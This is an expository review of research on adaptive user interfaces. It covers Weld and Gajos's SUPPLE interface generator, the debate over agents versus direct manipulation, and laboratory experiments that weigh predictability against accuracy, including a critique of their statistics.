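# Daniel Weld and Krzysztof Gajos on adaptive user interfaces and predictability

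## The dispute over interfaces that change themselves

An adaptive user interface is a set of menus, toolbars or dialog boxes that rearranges itself as a person uses it. Two examples became widely used around 2000. Microsoft Office 2000 hid menu items the user had not chosen for some time, and the Start menu in Windows XP used part of its space for shortcuts to programs the user opened often. Researchers had been arguing since the 1980s over whether such changes help people or just get in their way.

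The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Krzysztof Gajos took up the question together at the University of Washington, where Gajos was Weld's doctoral student. Weld's background was in artificial intelligence. In the early 1990s, he and Oren Etzioni built the Internet Softbot, a software agent that accepted a high-level request and worked out the steps needed to satisfy it. In their 1994 paper *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, he and Etzioni borrowed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being and urged researchers to build agents that avoid harm while carrying out requests.

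### Four terms and a toolbar

*Automatically Personalizing User Interfaces*, a 2003 survey by Weld, Anderson and colleagues of their group's work, distinguishes customization, a change the user directly requests, from adaptation, a change the software makes unasked, based on what the user has been doing. For example, if a word processor has an extra toolbar with room for eight buttons, dragging a button onto it is customization, while the software putting the button there itself is adaptation.

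The other two terms describe how the software fills the toolbar. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, call an adaptive algorithm predictable if it follows a strategy that users can easily model in their heads. "Show the eight buttons used most recently" is one such strategy. Accuracy is how often the button a person needs is already on the toolbar. If someone needs a button a hundred times and finds it there seventy times, accuracy is 70 percent. A program could be accurate but unpredictable. For example, a statistical model of a person's habits might put the needed button on the toolbar more often than the recency rule does, but leave the person with no idea why any given button is there.

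### Supporters and critics

In *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (2008), Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock described the dispute as one between enthusiasts from artificial intelligence and skeptics from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. That is roughly right, though the two camps were closer than this suggests.

Supporters of adaptive interfaces argued from the differences between users. In *Adaptive Systems*, Benyon (1993) described a database meant to let 80 percent of users complete a simple retrieval in under 25 seconds on average, with fewer than 10 percent making more than two errors over twelve tasks. With menus, users made few errors but averaged 33 seconds. With typed commands, they averaged 29 seconds. Three-quarters of them took 24 seconds and made less than one error on average, while the rest made more than two errors. Neither interface met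 the target, and giving everyone menus would have slowed the faster three-quarters by nine seconds a query. Benyon proposed that the designer specify several solutions and let the system match them to its users.

The database example shows a need for variety, but simply letting users choose between menus and commands would also meet that need. Benyon included "make both interfaces available" among the designer's options. He also set aside the question of whether people would find adaptive systems usable, saying that experimental evidence should decide whether an adaptive solution was desirable.

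Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents that learn a person's habits and act on their own initiative. She made the case in two conference debates, which Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. She reasoned that the web had grown too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people have to delegate. One of her laboratory's agents, Letizia, tracked the web pages a person visited, extracted keywords from them, and searched ahead through the links for other pages that might interest that person.

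Her opponent was Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and see the result at once. He argued in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that when an interface changes unexpectedly, users must stop to see what has changed. They may then grow anxious because they cannot tell what the change means, how to reverse it, or what will change next. Asking permission first only partly solves the problem, because the question also interrupts them. He saw plenty of discussion of software that models its users but little evidence that it worked. He was also concerned about responsibility, because people who cannot foresee what a system will do are badly placed to answer for it.

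In the debates, Maes agreed that users had to understand an agent and be able to take back control from it, and Shneiderman remarked that he might have written her closing slide himself. He in turn conceded "half a point". He did not object to adaptation below the surface, since a disk rearranges its storage and a car engine adjusts to the temperature without changing how people save a file or press the accelerator. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to subject matter. She said that Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organized data, while she designed for untrained people on a disorderly web, where a bad suggestion does almost no harm.

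Adaptive menus and toolbars are awkward for both Shneiderman and Maes. They move the very items the user is reaching for, so Shneiderman's concession does not cover them. But a wrong button on a toolbar is a minor mistake, much like Maes's unwanted web page. Researchers have to measure how much these changes disorient people and whether the saved clicks make up for it. Shneiderman ended by pleading with his audience to do studies with real users and real tasks.

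### The early experiments

Several studies existed already, and they did not agree.

In the first study, *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces* (1985), Greenberg and Witten had people look up names in a large telephone directory through layers of menus. Their program shortened each person's path to the names they looked up most, and people found names faster than with a fixed arrangement. Greenberg and Witten called their system highly constrained and warned that the result might not carry over to other interfaces, but they thought it refuted objections to adaptation in general.

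The success is a little surprising, because the program restructured its menus drastically. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues suggested in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) that the changes broke no habits because the directory had over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to have memorized their locations. A 1987 experiment by Trevellyan and Browne fits this explanation. It used similar menus, but each trial lasted for 100 interactions instead of the 30 in Greenberg and Witten's. According to the slides for Gajos and colleagues' 2006 talk, adaptation helped over the first 30 interactions and was neutral or harmful over the last 30. People had presumably begun to remember locations by then.

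The first clear failure came in *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989). In that study, 63 people did 24 tasks, half with menus in a fixed order and half with menus that moved the most frequently chosen items to the top. On the first set of tasks, people using the reordering menus were significantly slower. On the second set, the menu style made no difference to speed. Most participants (81 percent) preferred the fixed menus.

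Shneiderman was also behind the next success, the split menu, which puts a few frequently chosen items above a line and everything else below it in the usual order. Sears and Shneiderman, in *Split Menus* (1994), tested the design in workplaces, where it cut selection times by 17 to 58 percent, depending on the site and the menu. In a controlled experiment, split menus were faster than alphabetical ones, and people preferred them.

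Ten years later the same basic design failed. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere tested 27 students on three kinds of split menu, each with up to four items above the line. The static menu never changed. Students could customize the adaptable menu by clicking arrows to move items up or down. The adaptive menu rearranged itself, reserving two of the top places for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. To keep the task realistic, the researchers took the sequences of 200 selections from logs of an office assistant's use of Microsoft Word. They replaced the labels so that students couldn't rely on their knowledge of Word, turning the File menu, for example, into a list of cities.

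Students went through each sequence twice. On the second pass they averaged 307 seconds with the fixed menu, 319 with the customizable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the fixed one regardless of which they used first. The 22 students who set up their customizable menus properly were as fast with them as with the fixed menu. Four of the five who did not had used the customizable menu first, before seeing how a well-arranged menu could help them.

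The experiment's results on preference were less unfavorable to the adaptive menu. Fifteen students liked the customizable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the fixed one. Neither the customizable menu's lead over the adaptive one nor the adaptive menu's lead over the fixed one was statistically significant. Six people complained, though, that the adaptive menu was inconsistent.

In 2006, Gajos and colleagues suggested that split menus succeeded in 1994 and failed in 2004 because of how often the menus changed. Sears and Shneiderman's menus adapted once per session in the performance study and once per user in the longer one, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection. Gajos and colleagues suspected that such frequent change makes a menu less predictable, in which case the problem would be unpredictability rather than adaptation itself. This explanation is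 plausible, but they had not tested it.

The studies also used different baselines, which may matter as much. Sears and Shneiderman compared split menus with ordinary alphabetical ones. Findlater and McGrenere compared an adaptive split menu with the best possible fixed split menu, whose top four items they had picked by looking at the selections to come, information no real designer has. Their own figures allow a fairer comparison. On the first pass, nobody had yet customized the customizable menu, so it had nothing above its line and was in effect a plain Word menu. Students took 411 seconds with it, 327 with the ideal fixed menu and 354 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu therefore saved about 14 percent of the time compared with an ordinary menu. That figure somewhat overstates its advantage, because it started with the ideal four items in place, and Findlater and McGrenere report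 no significance test for this comparison. Still, the results of 1994 and 2004 contradict each other much less than the words "success" and "failure" imply.

### Lessons from a decade of built systems

Weld and colleagues had instead studied the problem by building adaptive interfaces and seeing what went wrong. Their 2003 survey covers about ten years of this work. They wanted interfaces to adapt because the alternatives did not scale. They observed that most people never use automatic line numbering in a word processor but legal secretaries depend on it, and that there will never be enough designers to study every user. Customization leaves the work to users, and most of them don't do it.

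The group had learned this last point from its own program SMARTEDIT, which learned repetitive text edits by watching the user do one or two of them and then offered to finish the job. It worked well in tests, but when the group released it within Emacs, a popular text editor, few people used it often. Weld and colleagues concluded that most repetitive tasks are short and doing them by hand is less trouble than starting a recorder.

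So the software would have to act without being asked, and Weld and Gajos shared the critics' worry about that. They wrote that adaptation could create confusing inconsistency and "rob the user of control". Their usual example of bad adaptation was Microsoft's self-shortening menus.

Their best evidence came from PROTEUS, a system that personalized websites for the small screens and slow wireless connections of handheld computers. PROTEUS searched through possible versions of a site, created by highlighting text, adding a shortcut link or cutting part of a page. It scored each version by expected utility, weighing the likely benefit to the individual visitor against the effort of scrolling and the wait for pages to load. In a small user study, most of the changes were good. The shortcuts were useful, and visitors almost never wanted the deleted material.

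PROTEUS still cut something important on rare occasions, and this hindered the user so badly that a system that was nearly always right could leave users worse off. Users also often missed a shortcut that PROTEUS had put in the right place, usually because its name wasn't descriptive enough.

Weld and colleagues thought more cautious scoring might fix the harmful deletions, but they saw better prediction as the deeper need. Their earlier models predicted a visitor's next page from the pages already visited. Shortcuts based on these predictions cut navigation effort by up to 40 percent, but the models did poorly with little data. The newer relational Markov model grouped pages by type. If a shopper went from a Nirvana album to a biography of Nirvana, the model could infer that the same shopper might go from a Pearl Jam album to a biography of Pearl Jam. In tests on academic and shopping sites,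 it performed as well with ten training examples as an ordinary model did with ten thousand.

Better prediction does not help if users don't notice the shortcut, so Weld and colleagues proposed "partitioned dynamicity", which separates the parts of an interface that change from the parts that stay the same. Users then know where to look for something new, and the changes do not disrupt their understanding of how everything else works. If the software predicts wrongly, they can still use the old method. The group sketched how this might work for someone who always prints on both sides of the paper, which then took six actions across several windows. The software would add a checkbox to the main print window and leave the original setting where it was. They hoped to produce such changes automatically with SUPPLE, the interface generator they were then building.

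Partitioned dynamicity was, as they said, a conjecture. Their examples were Yahoo's front page, where the news changed constantly within a fixed layout, and PowerPoint's box of recently used symbols; their counterexample was the menus of Office 2000. But a news page differs from a command menu in many ways besides its layout, and nobody had published a formal study of Microsoft's menus. Building systems can reveal unexpected problems, such as the unnoticed shortcuts, but it is a poor way to find out which property of a design caused them. A better predictor inside PROTEUS would have raised accuracy and quite possibly made the system harder to follow, and experience with the system could not have separated the two effects. Separating them required giving the same people the same tasks, varying the rule while holding accuracy steady, and then varying accuracy while holding the rule steady.

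## SUPPLE: building and testing an interface generator

SUPPLE, the program that Weld and Gajos were building when they proposed partitioned dynamicity, generates a whole interface instead of rearranging a finished one. The group had argued that there were too few designers to tailor interfaces to different users, and Gajos and Weld (2004), in *SUPPLE*, extended that argument to different devices. Their main example was a controller for a university classroom, which had to work on a touch panel in the room and which some teachers also wanted to use from their laptops and handheld computers.

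### From a description to an interface

SUPPLE starts from a functional specification, which describes what the interface must let people do but not how it looks. In the classroom, each of the three lights has a power switch and a brightness level from 0 to 10. The vent has a speed from 0 to 3, and the projector has a power switch and three inputs. The specification arranges these elements in a tree, with the lights in one group and the projector and its screen in another, so that SUPPLE can keep related controls together. The designer can add constraints, such as requiring the controls for all three lights to look the same.

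SUPPLE also needs a description of the device that gives its screen size and its widgets, the concrete components SUPPLE can use to build an interface. For example, SUPPLE might present a brightness level as a slider or a drop-down list, and a group as a set of tabs, a pop-up window or a single pane.

The third input is a usage trace, a record of which functions a person used and in what order. The trace refers to functions rather than widgets, so habits recorded on a desktop can shape the interface on a phone. The designer can supply a typical trace for people who have not used the program yet.

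SUPPLE then scores candidate interfaces with a cost function, which estimates how much effort the recorded activity would take. The cost of one element is:

(switches × effort of switching) + (entries × effort of entering) + (exits × effort of leaving) + (uses × effort of use)

Switching means moving between two parts of the same group, such as from one light to another. Entering and leaving mean moving into and out of the group. With tabs, switching takes one click. A pop-up window takes one click to open and one to close, but moving around inside it takes none. SUPPLE adds up the effort for every element in an interface and picks the interface with the lowest total.

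This invented example ignores entering and leaving. Suppose a small screen has room for either of two designs. One gives each of three lights its own tab with a slider, so each switch between tabs takes 3 units of effort and each setting takes 1. The other puts all three lights in a single pane but has to use compact drop-down lists, so switching takes no effort and each setting takes 2 units. A lecturer who uses the controller ten times and sets all three lights each time makes 20 switches and 30 settings. The total effort is 20 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 90 with the tabs and 30 × 2 = 60 with the single pane, so SUPPLE picks the single pane. Another lecturer uses the controller thirty times but sets only one light each time, making 30 settings and no switches. The total is then 30 with the tabs and 60 with the single pane, so SUPPLE picks the tabs.

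In *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces with Supple* (2010), Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock gave SUPPLE a usage trace for a real classroom controller in which someone always adjusted the lights one after another. SUPPLE then used less convenient widgets to make moving between the lights easier.

### Searching for the lowest cost

A stereo controller with 28 elements has 2.8 × 10^17 possible interfaces, far too many to score individually, so SUPPLE uses branch-and-bound search to rule out large groups without examining each one. Lower scores are better. SUPPLE assigns widgets one element at a time, trying the lowest-scoring widget first, until it has a complete interface. Then it goes back and tries alternatives. For each partial interface, it adds the scores of the widgets already chosen to the lowest score available for each remaining element. No completed version of that interface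 can score lower than this sum. If the sum is no lower than the score of the best complete interface so far, SUPPLE discards every interface that could be built from the partial one.

Constraint propagation removes the choices that no longer fit. If SUPPLE gives the vent a large slider, it works out how much space remains and rules out any widget that is now too big. If some element has no widget left, SUPPLE backtracks. Neither shortcut can discard a better interface than the one SUPPLE picks, so the result always has the lowest possible cost. Whether people like it or work well with it depends on how good the cost function is.

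Gajos and colleagues timed the search on eleven interfaces, each at 101 screen sizes. The simplest had 216 possible versions and the most complex was the stereo controller. The median time was under a second for every interface, and the worst case took about a minute. Medium-sized screens were the hardest. On a large screen nearly everything fits, so the first guess is usually good, and on a tiny one SUPPLE can quickly rule out most options. Searches that considered the elements in different orders got stuck at different screen sizes, so running them side by side and sharing the best score between them made the worst cases up to a hundred times faster.

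### Keeping the interface familiar

Generating a different interface for each device creates a new problem, because people may have to learn the same program several times. The group therefore added a penalty for differences from an interface the user already knows on another device:

new cost = original cost + α × difference

SUPPLE measures the difference widget by widget. It checks, for example, whether both widgets show all possible values, whether the values run across or down, and whether the user clicks or drags. The user can adjust α. At zero, SUPPLE ignores the familiar interface. As α rises, it gives up more convenience on the new device to preserve the resemblance. The 2010 paper illustrates this with the classroom controller but reports no test of whether the resemblance helps people learn the new version.

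The penalty applies to differences between devices, but an interface that SUPPLE keeps regenerating on one device could also become unfamiliar. Gajos and Weld warned in 2004 that frequent changes could be distracting. In their 2008 summary of the project, Gajos and colleagues expected interfaces fitted to a person's long-term needs to stay the same unless the user asked for a change.

Users can customize the interface by right-clicking on any part of it and choosing another widget or layout. They can also move, copy or delete controls. SUPPLE records these requests in a customization plan and applies the plan to the functional specification each time it generates the interface. A request for a slider becomes a constraint on the search, while moving a control changes the specification's tree. The changes therefore carry over to other devices unless a device lacks a suitable widget. Users can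 edit the plan and undo any change, and SUPPLE warns them if later changes depend on it.

To adapt to the task at hand, SUPPLE uses a split interface, the design that had done best in the group's laboratory experiments. It copies functions the user is likely to need into a marked adaptive area and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Improving User Interface Personalization*, Gajos, Hoffmann and Weld had already enabled SUPPLE to offer more than one route to the same function. This let SUPPLE carry out an idea the group had sketched for two-sided printing. When someone often chose landscape format, which took four clicks, SUPPLE added the setting to a "Common Activities" section of the main print window. Earlier split designs could copy only menu items or toolbar buttons, but SUPPLE can copy any control and redraw it to fit the space.

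The group also rebuilt part of the Ribbon, the strip of commands that replaced menus and toolbars in Microsoft Office 2007. Microsoft's Ribbon changes with the width of the window, but its designers had drawn the versions for different widths by hand. Moving a button would have disrupted all of those layouts, and Microsoft provided no way to move, copy, add or delete buttons. SUPPLE generates a new layout for each width, so it can include the user's changes. This is a good answer to the critics' concern about control, since here the automation makes customization possible. However, it is only a demonstration, and Gajos and colleagues did not measure whether users felt more in control.

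### Learning what a person prefers

SUPPLE's cost function has more than forty weights, which determine, for example, how much SUPPLE favors sliders over lists or avoids tabs. Setting them by hand was tedious and prone to error. In *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (2005), Gajos and Weld introduced ARNAULD, a program that learns the weights by showing people two versions of an interface and asking which they prefer.

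ARNAULD might show the brightness control for a light as a slider and as a drop-down list. If the person picks the slider, ARNAULD records that the slider must not cost more than the list:

weight of drop-down list + weight of drop-down list for a number ≥ weight of slider + weight of horizontal slider

However, sliders take up more space and may force SUPPLE to put the lights on separate tabs. ARNAULD therefore shows the person the two complete interfaces that would result and asks them to choose again. It also learns preferences from right-click customizations, which requires no extra questions.

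It then looks for weights that satisfy these inequalities by the widest possible margin. People sometimes contradict themselves, so ARNAULD allows violations but penalizes them. Finding the weights is a linear optimization problem, which an ordinary computer of the time could solve in under 200 milliseconds. The rival statistical method that Gajos and Weld tested needed about 40 seconds for an accurate answer. In simulations, ARNAULD needed about 25 answers to learn weights that produced nearly ideal interfaces. With the better of its two ways of choosing questions, this held even when a tenth of the answers were wrong.

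Four experienced programmers also tried ARNAULD. Two first set the weights by hand, and their later choices contradicted those weights 26 and 22 percent of the time. All four produced usable weights with ARNAULD in 10 to 15 minutes, while setting them by hand had taken 20 to 40. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even people who know the system well find it easier to recognize an interface they like than to describe their taste in numbers.

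### Measured ability and stated preference

A person's favorite interface is not necessarily the fastest for them. The group built another version of the system, SUPPLE++, that measures how well someone can use a mouse or other pointing device through a series of pointing, dragging, clicking and list-selection exercises. The software uses the results to build a model of the person's movements. SUPPLE++ then uses that model to choose the widgets, layout and target sizes that minimize the time the person is likely to need.

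This takes much longer to compute, from 3.6 seconds to 20.6 minutes. The time it takes to reach a button depends on where everything else is, so SUPPLE++ cannot calculate the time for each element separately. Instead, it estimates the shortest distance that any finished layout could allow. Without this estimate, one of the simpler interfaces took over five hours to compute.

Gajos and colleagues tested the results with 11 people with motor impairments and 6 able-bodied people. In the first session, participants answered ARNAULD's questions and did the movement exercises. In the second, on another day, they used the font and print windows from Microsoft Word 2003 and a third window invented for the study. Each window came in three versions: a standard design, one based on the person's stated preferences and one based on their measured ability. Participants did six sets of tasks with each version,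 the first for practice.

| Measure | Standard | Preference-based | Ability-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time saved, people with motor impairments | – | 10% | 28% |
| Time saved, able-bodied people | – | 4% | 18% |
| Error rate, all participants | 3.96% | 2.57% | 0.93% |
| Ease of use (1–7), people with motor impairments | 4.18 | 5.64 | 6.00 |
| Ease of use (1–7), able-bodied people | 4.38 | 5.00 | 5.29 |
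| Attractiveness (1–7), able-bodied people | 5.14 | 4.90 | 3.24 |

The ability-based designs saved time mainly by using widgets that needed only one click. Time spent operating widgets after the first click fell from 8.29 seconds per set of tasks to 0.84, while time moving between widgets hardly changed. The designs varied with the person. One man moved a trackball with his chin, quickly but inaccurately, so he got large targets and more scrolling. Another participant, who had muscular dystrophy, moved the mouse slowly but accurately, so got small targets in a single pane.

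People with motor impairments preferred both personalized versions to the standard one and found them less tiring. Able-bodied people also worked faster with the ability-based designs, saving 18 percent of their time, but found them unattractive. Overall, they had no detectable preference among the three versions, apparently because the time saved didn't make up for the designs' appearance.

Gajos and colleagues report that personalization narrowed the speed gap between the two groups by 62 percent. That roughly matches their averages if the able-bodied group keeps using the standard designs. If both groups switch to ability-based designs, the gap narrows by only about 40 percent, based on the same averages.

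The larger gain from measured ability suggests that people are poor judges of which interface will be fastest for them. But SUPPLE++ also had an advantage when the researchers timed the results, because it had optimized for speed, while ARNAULD had asked people what they preferred. Some of the benefit of both personalized versions over the standard designs may have come from the extra screen space they could use.

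The researchers also used a moving orange border to guide participants to the next control. This removed most of the time people would normally spend searching an unfamiliar window, because the researchers wanted to measure physical effort. SUPPLE had generated the personalized interfaces automatically, but they did not change while people used them. The study is good evidence for fitting an interface to someone's abilities once, but it did not test whether people can keep up with an interface that continues to change.

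### Obstacles to wider use

In the University of Washington's 2008 press release *For your eyes only*, Weld said the technology was "ready for prime time", and Gajos said that deploying it would require a radically different approach to designing interfaces.

The generator did work, as Weld said, but the 2010 paper explains why most existing software was not ready for it. In most programs, the code for the interface was inseparable from the code that did the work, so SUPPLE could not just replace the interface. Web applications were an exception, and the group planned to start there. Another obstacle was that designers usually begin by sketching concrete screens and would not want to write an abstract specification first. Gajos and colleagues hoped that software could infer the specification from a designer's sketches or from an existing interface. They also expected designers to keep making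 better interfaces than SUPPLE for typical users. SUPPLE's methods were best suited to dialog boxes and similar windows.

### Interfaces written by language models

Language models can now produce a complete interface from an ordinary request, without a hand-written specification. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to build interactive web pages in answer to users' prompts. Human raters preferred these pages to standard formatted text 82.8 percent of the time. When the alternative was a page made by a hired web developer, they preferred the generated page 35.3 percent of the time and the developer's page 50 percent of the time, and the rest were ties. The raters saw finished pages, so the minute or two that generation could take did not affect their judgment. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025)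 found that generated interfaces improved human preference by up to 72 percent over chat.

*Generative UI* measures whether people like a page when they first see it, but an adaptive interface has to work for someone who keeps coming back. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) adds a step much like ARNAULD, learning from a person's choices between interfaces in order to select from several that a language model generates. In tests on existing judgments, it predicted people's preferences more accurately than prompting a model did. A further study also measured preference, having 12 new users compare the interfaces it selected with those from three other methods.

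Some of this research discusses predictability in a different sense. *AlignUI* (2026) asked people to judge controls partly on whether they gave "results with no surprises". A slider can be predictable in that sense even if the user can't tell whether it will still be there the next day. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026) examined whether more structured instructions make refining a generated interface more predictable, which matters mostly to the person designing it.

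*Maru* (2026) comes closer to Weld and Gajos's question. It compares a generator that remembers a user's choices about structure from one request to the next with one that does not, and examines whether this memory makes later interfaces fit the user better and what drawbacks it has. This tests consistency, which probably helps people predict what they will get, but it does not measure how well they can predict it.

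In the position paper *The Interface of Theseus*, Bernstein (2026) expects software to build interfaces on demand and discard them after use, and cites both SUPPLE and the 2008 predictability experiment. Bernstein acknowledges that unpredictability has usually driven designers back to fixed interfaces, and that people would have no time to become familiar with disposable ones. Bernstein thinks disposable interfaces may be useful enough for people to accept this, and compares them to Napster, a file-sharing program that became popular despite being confusing. The paper offers no experiment, and the comparison isn't very reassuring, because people can eventually learn a confusing program if it stays the same but may use a disposable interface only once.

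## The laboratory experiments on predictability and accuracy

The experiments that favored the split interface took place inside Microsoft Word. Gajos and Weld published the first two in 2006 with Mary Czerwinski and Desney Tan of Microsoft Research. Earlier studies had shown that the number of clicks a design could save did not reliably predict how well people did with it. Gajos and colleagues suspected that people also see drawbacks in adaptation, such as having to notice a change or recover from a wrong guess, and that they accept an adaptive design when the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

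### Three designs in Microsoft Word

The researchers built three designs with different benefits and drawbacks. The split interface, which SUPPLE also uses, copied up to eight buttons onto an extra toolbar. The moving interface took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, which pushed the neighboring buttons aside and rearranged what remained in the menu. The highlighting design colored the buttons likely to be used magenta, without moving any. The moving interface should have saved the most clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach, while the split interface also copied buttons already in plain view.

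In the first experiment, 26 volunteers completed flowcharts, edited posters about countries and added color-coding to tables of quotations, using each design and an unchanging version of Word. The tasks required too much thought for differences in speed to show up, but the volunteers liked the split interface best. They found the highlighting distracting and rated it worse than no adaptation.

In his dissertation, *Automatically Generating Personalized User Interfaces*, Gajos (2008) reports that people felt as much in control with the split interface as with the unchanging one. Both averaged 6.12 on a 7-point scale, while the highlighting interface averaged 4.12. In his view, the split interface succeeded overall because it left the familiar parts of Word unchanged, so people could ignore the extra toolbar. The other two adaptive designs changed those parts whether people wanted help or not.

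The dissertation also shows that predictability depends on more than the rule for promoting buttons. The software promoted recently used buttons for half the volunteers and frequently used ones for the other half, which made no detectable difference to their preferences. The same two rules drove all three designs, but people rated the split interface's changes 6.58 for predictability and the other designs' changes 5.73 and 5.27. Changes apparently seem more predictable when they all happen in one place.

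The second experiment used a simpler task to measure speed. Word showed a picture of a button, and eight researchers had to find and click that button as quickly as possible, 52 times per trial. Compared with the unchanging interface, they were significantly faster with the split interface and only marginally faster with the moving one. The two adaptive designs did not differ significantly.

This experiment also compared two levels of accuracy. When the needed button was on the extra toolbar as well as in its usual place, people used the extra toolbar 81.0 percent of the time at 30 percent accuracy and 93.1 percent of the time at 70 percent accuracy. They were evidently more willing to use it when it was more accurate.

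The second experiment had only eight participants. The 2006 paper reports that the design significantly affected their ratings, but the effect disappeared when Gajos reanalyzed the ratings for his dissertation. Findlater and Gajos (2009) later pointed out in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* that the accuracy comparison also had a problem. The researchers had changed accuracy by changing the sequence of buttons people had to click, which may have altered the toolbar's behavior in other ways.

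### Random buttons against recent ones

For the 2008 study, the group kept the split interface and the clicking task but made the toolbar either easy or impossible to predict. The predictable version always showed the eight most recently used buttons. The unpredictable version replaced buttons at random, although Gajos and colleagues planned its contents so that the needed button appeared as often as they wanted. They tested each version at 50 and 70 percent accuracy, making four conditions.

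Twenty-three volunteers, all experienced with software like Microsoft Office, tried all four conditions in varying order. They clicked 60 buttons in each condition, and the first ten clicks did not count. Every button they needed was inside a pop-up menu on the left or in the center of the screen. The adaptive toolbar was at the upper right, far enough away that people had to look at it deliberately to see whether it could help.

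The researchers hypothesized that higher accuracy and greater predictability would each improve speed, satisfaction and utilization, which is how often people use the adaptive area when the button they need is there. They also expected predictability to affect satisfaction and utilization more than accuracy would, since designers generally held that a successful interface should be easy to learn.

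Participants noticed the difference between the two versions. After using a random version, 11 of the 23 described the toolbar as "random", "confusing" or otherwise unpredictable. In interviews afterwards, most correctly described the predictable version's rule. Many assumed that even the random toolbar was meant to predict what they needed.

The table gives the averages for each condition. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and a higher frustration rating means more frustration.

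| Measure | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Recent, 50% accurate | Recent, 70% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Duration (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Utilization | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Feeling of control | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Usefulness | 3.36 | 4.77 | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| Frustration | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| Predictability | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.82 | 4.43 |

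Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent cut the average time for a set of clicks from 197 seconds to 177, or about 10 percent. It also raised utilization, the share of the time people used the toolbar when it had the button they needed, from 70.6 to 86.4 percent. Together, the higher accuracy and utilization increased the share of all needed buttons that people got from the toolbar from about 35 percent to about 60 percent.

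Predictability had no significant effect on speed or utilization. Sets took an average of 188 seconds with the predictable toolbar and 186 with the random one, and utilization was 78 and 79 percent, respectively. The study had only 23 participants and could have missed a small effect, but these averages don't suggest one.

The ratings were more favorable to predictability. People found the predictable toolbar more predictable and knew better when it would have what they needed, though these two results mainly confirm that its rule was easier to follow. Their average rating for feeling in control also rose, from 3.73 with the random toolbar to 4.73 with the predictable one. Higher accuracy raised this rating nearly as much, from 3.80 to 4.66, and made the toolbar seem more useful, less frustrating and better for efficiency.

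Gajos and colleagues then compared the predictable toolbar at 50 percent accuracy with the random one at 70 percent. The results did not support their third hypothesis. People were faster with the random toolbar and used it more. They also found it more useful, less frustrating and better for efficiency, and rated the predictable toolbar significantly higher only on predictability.

Afterwards, 16 of the participants did extra tasks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. After seeing which button they needed, they looked first at the adaptive toolbar 79 percent of the time at high accuracy and 66 percent at low accuracy. Of these looks, 34 percent were fruitless with the predictable toolbar, compared with 41 percent with the random toolbar, which was close to the 40 percent expected by chance. People may therefore have had some sense of when looking there would help.

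In their 2008 summary for artificial intelligence researchers, Gajos and colleagues suggested that this probably reduced search time and mental effort. But the eye-tracking sample was too small to be conclusive, and the predictable toolbar saved no time in the main experiment.

### What the comparison can support

Random replacement was meant to represent the worst case, a learning algorithm that nobody can understand. This strengthens the case for such algorithms in one way, because most would show some pattern and so should be easier to follow than pure chance. But random behavior is also easy to deal with, because people can check the toolbar every time instead of forming habits. A learning algorithm might behave consistently for a week and then change when the person starts a new project, making the habits they had formed useless.

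The result also depends on the sizes of the two changes, and a 20-point gain in accuracy can't be measured on the same scale as a switch from random to recently used buttons. If the researchers had raised accuracy by only five points, predictability might have had the larger effect. Gajos and colleagues recognized this and called for research into when one effect outweighs the other.

The switch to recent buttons may also have been a smaller change than it looks. On average, people rated the predictable toolbar 4.12 for predictability, barely above the middle of the scale. Most understood the rule, but the computer chose which button they needed next, so they had to remember whether that button was among the last eight. Someone formatting their own document has a better idea of what they have just been doing, so the rule might help more in real work than in the laboratory.

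The toolbar's mistakes did little harm in the experiment. If it didn't have the right button, people had only wasted a glance and could use the ordinary menu, which never changed. Gajos's dissertation describes an experiment by Tsandilas and schraefel in which the software shrank menu items it predicted the user would not need. Accuracy mattered more there, because a wrong prediction made the right item harder to select. Unpredictability might also do more harm in such a design. Each set of clicks in the 2008 study took at most five minutes, so people had little time to form habits that an unpredictable toolbar could disrupt.

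The study did not measure trust. Utilization is an indirect sign of it, but people may use a toolbar more often simply because they know it is usually right. Participants were very good at judging accuracy, estimating the two levels at 50.0 and 69.0 percent on average. The study also had no condition without an adaptive toolbar, so it cannot show whether the less accurate versions were better than none.

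The statistical analysis also has a weakness. For speed and utilization, the researchers used a test that accounts for the same person appearing in all four conditions, but they don't mention adjusting for this in the ordinal logistic regression they used for the ratings. Omitting this adjustment usually makes differences between conditions harder to detect, so the significant results for individual questions are probably sound, but the researchers may have missed smaller benefits of predictability. For example, average confusion fell from 3.75 with the random toolbar to 3.09 with the predictable one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

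The researchers' test of all the ratings combined is less reliable because it apparently treats one person's answers to several questions about the same toolbar as independent. They also list 1,049 answers for this test, but 22 people rating four toolbars on the eight reported questions could have given at most 704.

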